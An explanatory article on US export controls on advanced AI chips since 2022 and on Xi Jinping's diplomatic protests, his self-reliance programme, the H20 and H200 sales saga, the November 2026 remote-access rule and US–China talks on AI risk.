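# Xi Jinping's response to US chip export controls

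## What the US controls restrict and why Washington imposed them

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrict China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These rules ban the sale of listed goods abroad or require a government licence for it. Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party leader, calls the policy containment, meaning an effort to hold back China's development as a whole and not only its military. He has responded with diplomatic protest and a drive for self-reliance, which means making key technologies, above all chips, at home. The dispute now affects what the two governments can agree on about the dangers of AI, and whether anyone can govern AI by limiting the computing power that goes into it.

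### Why chips, and why the United States

People in the field call that computing power "compute". A large AI model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, and a developer trains it by repeatedly adjusting those numbers to improve its output. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition on huge tables of numbers, and specialised chips do many thousands of these operations at once. One of the Biden administration's regulatory thresholds covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia launched in 2022, performs at best about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a single H100 would need more than 3,000 years to perform that many.

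Developers therefore connect tens of thousands of chips together. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) describes clusters that need more power and cooling than a single data centre can supply and are now spread over several. Running a finished model for millions of users also takes a large number of chips.

No country makes these chips alone. Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD design them in the United States, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of them. The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes mainly from South Korea. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. American firms supply much of the design software and many of the factory tools. This is the basis for Washington's foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over certain goods made abroad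 with American technology. TSMC therefore needs an American licence to make a restricted chip in Taiwan for a Chinese customer.

The controls still depend on allies. In June 2026, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply. In *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*, Martindale (2026) counted ASML among the key bottlenecks in chipmaking and noted continuing tension over further American restrictions.

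### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the controls. It released the first set on 7 October 2022 and published it six days later. According to a summary on the legal site JD Supra, the rules targeted how China sources, develops and produces semiconductors. They covered powerful chips, computers containing them, and chipmaking equipment. A chip fell under the controls if it was fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that did arithmetic at the same speed but exchanged data more slowly.

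A year later the bureau closed that gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the 2022 rule's test of link speed and relied mainly on total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the TPP stays the same. (Nvidia's brochures often quote speeds twice as high, which assume that the chip can skip over zeros, but TPP excludes that gain.) A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China, and somewhat weaker chips can need one too if they pack their performance into a small area.

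According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the 2023 changes also require exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the shipment goes to an office elsewhere. This requirement has applied since November 2023.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls further up the supply chain to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* records 140 additions on the same day to the Entity List, a register of organisations that may receive American goods only under licence.

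In its last days, the Biden administration extended the chip controls worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for close allies. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, it also covered the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies never had to comply. In May 2025, after protests from industry and American partners, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, which took eighteen months.

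### The remote-access rule of November 2026

All these rules governed where chips went, so a Chinese company could still use chips it could not buy by renting time on a data centre abroad over the internet. The bureau itself had declared this remote access lawful. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which the bureau reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export.

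Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that in one such deal ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, used more than 2,000 of the chips in Norway through Spring, a Singaporean subsidiary. The data-centre company in the deal, Britain's Nscale, got 73% of its 2025 revenue from Spring.

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule that took effect on publication on 19 November, before the public had commented. The bureau continued to control exports of the hardware and made the licence depend on who would use it, rather than declaring cloud rental an export. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" throughout, which has been the Trump administration's official name for all AI since September.

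In a deal like the Norwegian one, the first question is who the customer is. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under American arms embargoes, which includes China. Spring's address in Singapore and the data centre's location in Norway would make no difference.

The licence requirement also depends on computing power, and applies when the data centre will give such customers access to more than 12 million TPP in total. At 15,800 TPP per H100, that is about 760 chips. The newer B200 rates at around 36,000 TPP by the same calculation, so about 330 of them reach the threshold and 2,000 provide about six times that amount. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the count covers "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance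 workloads as one system, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting chips among them.

This ceiling is low by the standards of the leading developers. At 40% of peak speed, a realistic rate for a large training run, 760 H100s would take over ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The threshold therefore covers much more than the training of record-breaking models. Adapting an existing model, or running one for paying users, can easily need more than 760 chips, and the bureau names both training and running models among its targets.

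Whoever ships or transfers the chips with "knowledge" of that use must get a licence. The duty can also arise later, for example if a data centre buys chips for European clients and then turns them over to a Chinese one. The owner or operator must apply at that point. The bureau will judge applications case by case. Data centres that were already serving such customers before publication have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Nvidia has warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could now expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

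One large exemption covers "commercial recommender systems", the software that shops and social networks use to choose what to show each user. According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), the customer must use the computing exclusively for that purpose, and reporting requirements apply. ByteDance could plausibly claim the exemption for chips that pick videos for TikTok but could not claim it for chips that train a chatbot, though the two uses are hard to tell apart from outside the data center.

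Separately, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of how much computing power the chips provide. The bureau sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries, meaning that chips sent there may travel on to China. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The bureau also threatens import restrictions and a lower standing in the export-control system for governments that tolerate evasion.

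The rule also affects chip factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) had already required manufacturers to presume that an advanced chip was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise, and the new rule gives them fewer ways to do so. Within days, TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026) lists smartphone, television and car chips among those at risk, some made with decade-old processes.

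Lawyers expect disputes over the legal status of earlier remote-access deals. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions on the subject "significant but contestable", and data centres could cite the opinions of 2009 and 2014 to challenge them.

### The case for the controls

Washington's official reason for the controls is military. When it revised the 2023 rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security said they were aimed at chips "critical for military advantage". The 2026 rule lists more concerns: better weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms, and disinformation. The chips have no separate military version. The same H100 can help simulate a warhead or run a translation service, so keeping it from an army also means keeping it from many civilians.

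In a speech in September 2022, three weeks before Washington issued the first rules, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. For advanced chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". That aim is broader than denying weapons to China's military, because the United States can also keep its lead by slowing China down.

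In October 2022, Sullivan described the policy as "small yard, high fence", a phrase that policy analysts, including Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, had used since 2018. It meant that the government would strictly guard a small set of technologies that matter for security while ordinary trade continued. This was his response to the worry that such a policy has no natural limit. In April 2023, he said at the Brookings Institution that the measures were tailored and were not the "technology blockade" Beijing complained about.

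The controls have certainly become stricter since, but it is harder to argue that they are still narrow. They began with top-end chips and chipmaking tools, expanded to memory and foreign subsidiaries, and now cover data centres anywhere in the world, depending on who their tenants are. Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises affected companies, describes an effort to limit the compute available to Chinese firms "for military and civilian purposes". In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the November rule as a way to "protect America's lead in the AI race".

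Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given a different reason for wanting a lead. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he worried that AI was growing powerful faster than researchers were learning to understand what happens inside it. He argued that developers in democracies could not slow down if they were only just ahead of China. Export controls could give them a large enough lead to take time to make their systems safe and still reach powerful AI first.

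The argument is coherent, but it works only if the lead is long enough to be useful and the companies that hold it give some of it up, even though their nearest rivals are usually other American companies. Export rules cannot ensure either condition. Amodei also has a commercial interest, since Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that the controls are supposed to slow.

### A divided administration

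The Trump administration has never decided whether to sell chips to China or withhold them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has argued that Chinese developers who build on American chips will stay dependent on them. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 to China, citing the security benefits of American leadership in AI. Moolenaar cites the same goal in arguing for restrictions.

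The November rule came from the officials who wanted tighter controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to a CNN report that ChinaTechNews reprinted as *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), the Commerce Department had resisted new restrictions for some time while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer pushed for them. Bessent had also confronted Lutnick over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major buyer of Nvidia chips. American investigators had suspected the company since 2024 of diverting the chips to China.

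Trump, who was due to meet Xi that week, made light of the dispute, saying that one of the two secretaries "wants to be friendly with China" while the other wanted "a blow-up". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the rule "the first good-faith effort to actually close loopholes" in a year and a half. Lutnick's department must enforce the rule, although it had not wanted it.

Soon afterwards, the department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List, Shilov (2026) reported on 25 November in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. Congress will probably pursue the matter further. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned in November after reports of a relationship with a woman who worked at Megaspeed, has agreed to appear before three House committees. A chip bill is also pending in the Senate, and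 Morrison Foerster note predictions of "intense congressional oversight" of how the administration handles diversion. The new Congress convenes in January 2027, about six weeks before the 90 days run out for data centres with Chinese customers.

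## Xi's case against the controls and his policy of self-reliance

In July 2021, fifteen months before the first chip rules, Xi asked political parties around the world to oppose technology blockades, according to *Xi calls for joint opposition to technology blockade* (2021), a dispatch from China's state news agency, Xinhua. Washington had already cut off the telecoms company Huawei from chips made with American technology.

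His call for self-reliance is older still. *Xi Jinping Puts ‘Indigenous Innovation’ and ‘Core Technologies’ at the Center*, from DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, describes a tour of high-tech plants that Xi made after a speech in April 2018. On the tour, he urged self-reliance and praised what China had built in isolation during the Cold War. Both the complaint and the policy therefore came before the 2022 controls, though the controls gave Xi a much better example of why he thought China needed the policy.

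### What Xi has said, and to whom

Xi opened the Communist Party's twentieth congress on 16 October 2022, nine days after Washington released the first rules. In his written report, *Uphold Socialism with Chinese Characteristics and Strive in Unity* (2022), he described foreign attempts to "blackmail, contain, blockade, and exert maximum pressure on China". Chips can be only part of what he meant, because the passage reviews the previous five years and follows paragraphs on Hong Kong and Taiwan. *China's 20th Party Congress Report*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that he left the line out when he spoke. He did say in the speech that China would "resolutely win the battle in key core technologies", which TechCentral's *Xi pledges victory in tech battle after US chip curbs* (2022) took as a sign of concern about the American rules.

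Xi met Biden in Bali a month later. According to *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Bali* (2022), the summary published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi said that starting "a technology war" violated market principles and trade rules, and that containment would only strengthen Chinese resolve. As a government's own account of the meeting, the summary may omit or reword what was said.

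Xi made his bluntest remark to a domestic audience. On 6 March 2023 he told business delegates to China's political advisory body that Western countries led by the United States had subjected China to all-round "containment, encirclement and suppression" (遏制、围堵、打压), which had brought unprecedented challenges for its development. The remark appears in the Chinese text, CCTV's *正确引导民营经济健康发展高质量发展* (2023), but the English summary printed below that text on a China Daily page omits it while keeping the growth figures from the same paragraph.

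In November 2023, Xi objected to the export controls directly to Biden at Woodside, near San Francisco. According to *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he said that export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests". He said that stifling China's technology was a way to contain its development and deprive its people of their right to develop. He also said that outside forces would not stop China's growth, and asked Biden to lift the sanctions.

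In 2023 the Dutch government began requiring licences to export machines that make advanced chips (VOA's *Chinese Leader to Dutch PM* (2024)). When prime minister Mark Rutte visited Beijing on 27 March 2024, Xi told him that "no force can stop" China's scientific and technological progress, and that technological barriers would only lead to division and confrontation (Xinhua's *Xi meets Dutch PM in Beijing* (2024)). Six days later, Xi told Biden by phone that American measures were "not 'de-risking,' but creating risks". He added that China would not "sit back and watch" if Washington insisted on containing its high-tech development.

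The two governments' accounts of that call differ. In Xinhua's *Xi, Biden hold phone talks* (2024), Biden says that the United States does not want to curtail China's development. The White House reported a firmer answer, quoted in Hong Kong Free Press' *Phone call sees Joe Biden and Xi Jinping clash* (2024), that Washington would keep preventing the use of US technology against US security "without unduly limiting trade and investment". Dominic Chiu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, cited in South China Morning Post's *Call between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden conveys stability, deep disconnect*, read Xi's warning as a sign that Beijing would prepare ways to retaliate, and a year later China had one ready.

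At his last meeting with Biden as president, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Xi criticised Washington using Jake Sullivan's own slogan, saying that "small yard, high fences" was not what a major country should pursue. He said this in his opening remarks, which both sides recorded, and the Biden administration's *Remarks in a Meeting With President Xi Jinping of China* (2024) gives the interpreter's words. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers the rest of the meeting and reports that he listed China's right to development as one of four red lines, along with Taiwan. He also said that countries should not "overstretch the national security concept" or use it as a pretext to contain others. He applied the same phrase to AI in July 2026, in his *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*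 (2026) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

### How well the argument holds up

Xi's overall argument is that China has a right to develop, and that the controls obstruct its development in the name of national security even though much of what they block is ordinary commerce. In his view, they also damage supply chains that other countries depend on, and they will fail anyway.

The right to development has some standing outside China. The UN General Assembly declared one in 1986, with only the United States voting against. But a right to develop does not obviously include a right to buy another country's best chips, and Washington can answer that it is merely declining to sell. That answer is much more convincing for Nvidia than for TSMC or ASML. Xi's complaint is strongest when the United States tells a Taiwanese manufacturer what it may make for a Chinese customer, or presses the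 Dutch to withhold a machine, because it is then interfering in other people's trade.

American officials have supplied some of Xi's best evidence that the controls are about more than national security, since Sullivan and Moolenaar both spoke of keeping a lead over China as well as of weapons. The military case for the controls still holds, because nobody has found a way to sell chips that only civilians can use.

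Xi also treats technology as a security matter. In his June 2024 *Speech at the Nationwide S&T Conference, National Science and Technology Awards Conference*, he told scientists that innovation must "guarantee high-level security" and that China must hold the "lifeline" of science and technology in its own hands. If chips are that important to China's security, it is hard to fault Washington for thinking they matter to its own. Xi gave Beijing's reply in Lima, where he said that every country may protect itself but not by holding others back. There is a real distinction between building your own chips and blocking someone else's, but it doesn't settle what a government should do when it believes a rival's army will use the chips it sells.

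China's own export controls weaken Xi's complaint about supply chains. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets in electric motors, missiles and factory machinery. In April 2025, during the tariff fight with Trump, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of them. That October it announced a much wider system, which would have covered goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value, with case-by-case review for uses in the most advanced chips. The system followed the same logic as Washington's foreign direct product rule, which also applies to goods made abroad.

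China used its hold on rare earths "to extract concessions on tariffs and export controls", according to Bloomberg's *Xi touts China's AI, chip wins in triumphant New Year's speech* (2025). Xi and Trump agreed a one-year truce in South Korea at the end of October. China suspended its October measures, and the United States suspended a new rule that extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. Both suspensions were due to expire on 10 November 2026, according to Terzer's *What the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing delivered for business* (2026), an analysis for the consultancy Sinolytics.

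China's commerce ministry defended the rare-earth controls in October 2025. It said that they were not a ban, that the metals have military uses, that civilian buyers who met the requirements would get licences, and that the United States had been abusing export controls for years. An American official could make the first three points about chips, so Beijing can't object to export controls as such. It can only complain about who started the restrictions and why. Washington plainly started those on chips. The history is less clear for rare earths, because China restricted exports by quota until it lost a case at the World Trade Organization in 2014.

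Xi also claims that the controls cannot work because no force can stop China's progress. Yet he spent part of the Woodside summit asking Biden to lift them, saying that they hurt Chinese interests and that Chinese businesses deserved fair, nondiscriminatory treatment. The two positions are compatible if Xi means only that the controls cannot stop China for good, since they could still delay Chinese companies by years and cost them a great deal of money. But Sullivan's stated aim was a large lead, and a delay of several years is a lead. Washington could therefore accept Xi's claim and still think the controls worth having.

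Xi also says that pressure only strengthens Chinese resolve, which is hard to reconcile with his objection to the controls. If they sped up China's chip industry more than they slowed it down, Beijing should welcome them. Its behaviour since 2025 suggests that part of the Chinese government does see some benefit in a market with fewer American chips.

### The self-reliance programme

In the Party Congress report, Xi set China the goal of reaching "great strength and self-reliance in science and technology" by 2035. He planned to do this through a "new system for mobilizing resources nationwide", under which the Party leadership picks the most important technologies and directs laboratories, universities and companies to work on them. The state had money for this, and by Xi's figures, national spending on research and development had risen from 1 trillion to 2.8 trillion yuan in a decade.

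Self-reliance in chips is hard for such a system because it has to cover the whole supply chain, and a gap at any step holds back the rest. Huawei can design an AI processor, but Chinese firms must also manufacture it without ASML's best machines, supply the fast memory, and write software good enough that developers will give up Nvidia's.

In February 2023 Xi told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's 24-member top leadership, that China urgently needed to strengthen basic research and "solve key technology problems from the source", according to Reuters' *'Achieve a high level of tech self-reliance,' says Xi Jinping*. Japan and the Netherlands had reportedly agreed the month before to join the American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. Basic research would take time to ease the immediate shortage. The government also funded factories, setting up the third round of its national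 chip fund in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion.

At the April 2025 study session on AI, Xi was franker than he usually is with foreign leaders. The Sun Malaysia's *Xi says China must 'overcome' AI chip challenges* reports that he acknowledged China still had "gaps" and called for a concentrated effort on advanced chips and core software to build an "autonomous AI system". He listed intellectual property rules, taxes, public procurement and access to infrastructure as the tools. Procurement may be the most important of these for a chipmaker. A Chinese company whose processor is slower than Nvidia's needs customers who will buy it anyway, so that it can earn money and fix the processor's faults.

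Xi's tone had changed by New Year's Eve. In his televised address, he celebrated breakthroughs in chip research and China's large AI models, and Bloomberg noted that he no longer listed "external uncertainties" among the country's challenges, as he had a year earlier. A public holiday address is weak evidence about the state of an industry. The admission he made to the Politburo eight months earlier deserves more weight because it ran against the message he normally wants to send.

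The current Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, keeps chips near the top of its priorities. In its October 2025 recommendations for the plan, the Party's Central Committee called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in a group of core technologies, listing integrated circuits first. That December, Xi told an economic planning conference that semiconductors, aerospace and biomedicine were emerging "pillar industries". The Party published the remark in February 2026, and Trivium China's *Xi identifies chips, aerospace, and biomedicine as "pillar industries"* (2026) interpreted it as a promise of serious government support.

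### The H20 and H200: a sale both governments blocked

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rules. It performs about 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 148 × 16, or roughly 2,400. That is half the threshold of 4,800 and less than a sixth of the H100's TPP. But its memory is faster than the H100's, which makes the H20 quite good at running trained models.

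In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and sales stopped. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of the revenue in return.

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" in the H20 that could locate a chip or shut it down remotely. Nvidia denied that any existed. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted to require location tracking in exported chips, which gave its suspicion some basis but was not evidence that the H20 had back doors. Officials then pressed Chinese companies to avoid the chip, and in September they told large buyers to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another processor Nvidia had made for China.

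Trump raised the offer in December 2025, saying he would allow sales of the H200, a full-strength chip with the H100's processor and more memory, for a 25% share of the revenue. The Commerce Department eased its licensing rule the next month. By May 2026 Washington had cleared around ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each could buy up to 75,000 H200s, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). One company's allowance is about 1.2 billion TPP (total processing performance), nearly a hundred times the amount of rented computing that has required a licence since November.

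Almost none of the chips arrived. Terzer wrote in May that Chinese buyers had paused their orders after guidance from Beijing. In July an American trade official said "very few" had been delivered to China and Hong Kong, and in September Stan reported that Chinese customs was still blocking the shipments.

The Chinese government calls the controls containment, yet it turned down the chips once it could have them. Howard Lutnick's argument for selling them probably best explains why. He says American chips keep Chinese developers dependent, and Beijing appears to agree about the effect but to want the opposite. Every H200 that Alibaba buys is an order that Huawei doesn't get. Terzer similarly sees China's interest in a calmer relationship as a way to gain time to become self-sufficient in semiconductors and the machines that make them.

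The H20's history gives Beijing another reason to pursue self-reliance. Within about four months of 2025, Washington allowed sales of the chip, stopped them, and allowed them again for a fee. Planners would not want a national AI industry to depend on such an unpredictable supply.

Chinese companies don't necessarily share their government's preference. The Norwegian data-centre deal gave ByteDance, one of the cleared buyers, newer chips than the H200 without bringing any through Chinese customs.

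The affair also indicates that when Xi asks Washington to lift its restrictions, he wants fewer American chips than China's companies would like to buy. Washington has offered chips but withheld the chipmaking machines, which would suit his policy much better. A Chinese factory could use a machine from ASML to make chips for years, while an H200 only adds to the stock of foreign chips that China is trying to replace.

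### Shenzhen, November 2026

The Commerce Department announced the remote-access rule on 16 November, shortly before Xi was due to host the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. China's ministries responded the next day. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", using Beijing's usual term for American law applied abroad. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), he also promised "necessary" steps in response and repeated Xi's charge that Washington overstretches the concept of national security.

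The commerce ministry said that the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and asked Washington to return to consultation. It was more specific about the conditions for a response, saying China would take countermeasures should the United States "insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry named a measure or a date. They hardly needed to, since governments and carmakers had learned in 2025 that China could restrict rare earth supplies.

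Xi spoke the next day and used none of this language. He told business leaders that "unilateralism and protectionism are rampant" and asked for supply chains to stay "stable and unimpeded" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, 2026). On 19 November, the day the rule took effect, he called for an "open, fair, just and nondiscriminatory environment" for cooperation in science and technology (*Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the 33rd APEC Economic Leaders' Meeting*, 2026). He had asked Biden for nearly the same thing at Woodside and said who was discriminating, but in Shenzhen he didn't name a country.

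Xi's wording was mild, but his position had not softened. He was hosting the summit, inviting foreign companies to invest, and meeting Trump that week. He had also kept to general terms at the World AI Conference in July, but he has named the United States when making the complaint to American presidents in private and to Chinese audiences. Because the ministries put the threat on record in their statements, Xi has room to negotiate and can still present himself to Trump and the other leaders as the defender of open trade.

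## Chip controls in the US–China talks on AI

The countermeasures that China's ministries threatened in November 2026 would probably affect trade. Beijing could also withhold cooperation on the dangers of AI. Officials from both countries have discussed those dangers on and off since 2024, while the US kept expanding the controls. China protested about the controls at some of these meetings and apparently did not raise them at others. No published account describes China making cooperation conditional on relief from the controls.

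Much of the evidence comes from readouts, the summaries each government publishes after a meeting. When a readout doesn't mention chip controls, it is hard to tell whether they never came up or the government preferred to leave them out.

### Geneva, May 2024

At Woodside in November 2023, Xi and Biden agreed that their experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation included officials from the Commerce Department, which writes the chip export rules. According to the Chinese readout, published in full by the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs (2024), China sent officials from its technology and industry ministries and its internet regulator. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. The choice of a specialist in US relations suggests that Beijing saw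 the talks partly as a matter of US–China relations.

The two governments described the tone in similar terms, but each published its own grievance and omitted the other's. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) records that the Americans raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", and does not mention chips. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the Chinese account, leaves out that accusation and reports that China stated its "solemn position on the U.S. restrictions and repression" in AI. That wording is broader than chips and would also cover the investment screening that Xi had complained about at Woodside.

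China protested the chip controls at the Geneva talks but made no demand about them. In its readout of the talks, it also said it was ready to strengthen communication with Washington, though it wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI.

The meeting produced no agreement, and more than two years passed before the governments held another official dialogue on AI. The chip dispute may have contributed to the delay. A week after Geneva, RSIS (2024), a Singaporean school of international studies, pointed to China's complaint and warned that nobody could fully separate talks on AI from the wider relationship. But an American election and the tariff fight of 2025 also fell in this period, and either could have stalled the talks on its own.

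### Lima, November 2024

Xi and Biden went further than their experts had when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi also criticised the "small yard, high fences" policy at this meeting. Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that it was the first time the two countries had made this statement. The United States had already adopted the principle for its own arsenal in 2022, so China was the side that changed its position.

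Beijing seems to have agreed to the statement reluctantly. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cited earlier reports that Washington had been pressing for it, and noted that the Chinese readout left it to the last sentence of the main text. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) also lists agreement on addressing the risks of AI systems and on developing military AI prudently. China's main readout omits both points, but they appear in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a separate text that the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson released a few hours later.

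The spokesperson's text lists AI among the "common understandings" and American "suppression" of Chinese technology among the differences, alongside Taiwan and the South China Sea. Biden defended the controls and did not offer to ease them.

The Lima meeting is strong evidence that China does not make agreements on AI conditional on relief from chip controls, since Xi complained about the controls, won no concessions, and still agreed on AI and nuclear weapons. However, the agreement did not require China to change its forces, disclose anything or let anyone check its compliance, and Sullivan described it as a starting point that needed more work through military channels. China might still demand something in return for a more demanding commitment.

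Washington restricted exports of memory chips to China the next month. China retaliated by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in electronics and weapons, but it did not withdraw from the nuclear statement.

### Beijing, May 2026

Chips looked certain to come up when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Nvidia's H200 sales to China were still stalled. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was not on the White House's first list of sixteen business leaders for the trip. He joined when Trump's plane stopped in Alaska on 13 May, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai.

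After the two presidents met, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Bloomberg TV that chip export controls had not come up at the meeting (Hunnicutt 2026, Reuters). He also said that the controls were not "a major topic", which is a slightly weaker claim. He was describing only the bilateral meeting, and the subject could have come up the day before, when the countries' trade teams held their own talks.

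The Chinese documents are even less informative. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mentions neither chips nor AI. *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026) doesn't mention them either, although Wang said in it that each country should respect the other's "right to development". Xi had used the same phrase in Lima when he objected to technology controls.

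Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 19 May that the two presidents had constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments. The ministry's first two accounts had left out this agreement, which Beijing was willing to confirm within days, so the absence of chips from those accounts is weak evidence on its own that Xi did not raise the controls. The main evidence for that is what Greer said.

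CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, written the following week, noted that Washington had issued no statement to match China's announcement. However, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told CNBC that the countries would set up a "protocol", in particular to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to an AFP report in the Malay Mail. Starting with non-state actors was convenient because neither government had to treat the other as the threat.

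China also had a reason to talk. In April Anthropic had limited the release of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials first suspected hype, or a pretext for restricting China's access, but then began to worry that American companies would have cyber tools that China lacked, leaving Chinese networks exposed. Even with more H200s, China would still face that danger, which a channel for handling cyber incidents might reduce.

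Beijing had not entirely stopped complaining about controls. The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing* reports that China's commerce ministry spent the days before the summit attacking the MATCH Act, a bill that Congress had not yet passed. The bill would tighten restrictions on chipmaking machines and press the Netherlands and Japan to match them.

The summit did not give the chip dispute a new forum. Trump and Xi set up a Board of Trade, but it appears to cover only "non-sensitive goods". *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* (Liu, 2026), an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, concludes that this excludes advanced semiconductors and AI.

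### New York and Washington, September 2026

The next recorded conversation about AI took place during a trade negotiation on 20 September, when Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and Greer in New York to discuss economic issues. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions in one sentence that they also discussed AI, but gives no details.

Diplomats and technology officials had handled the Geneva talks, but now the people who negotiated over tariffs and rare earths were also discussing AI. Bessent and Greer were also among the officials who wanted tighter chip controls. If the two governments were keeping AI safety separate from chips, they were doing so by choice, since the negotiators for both subjects were at the same talks.

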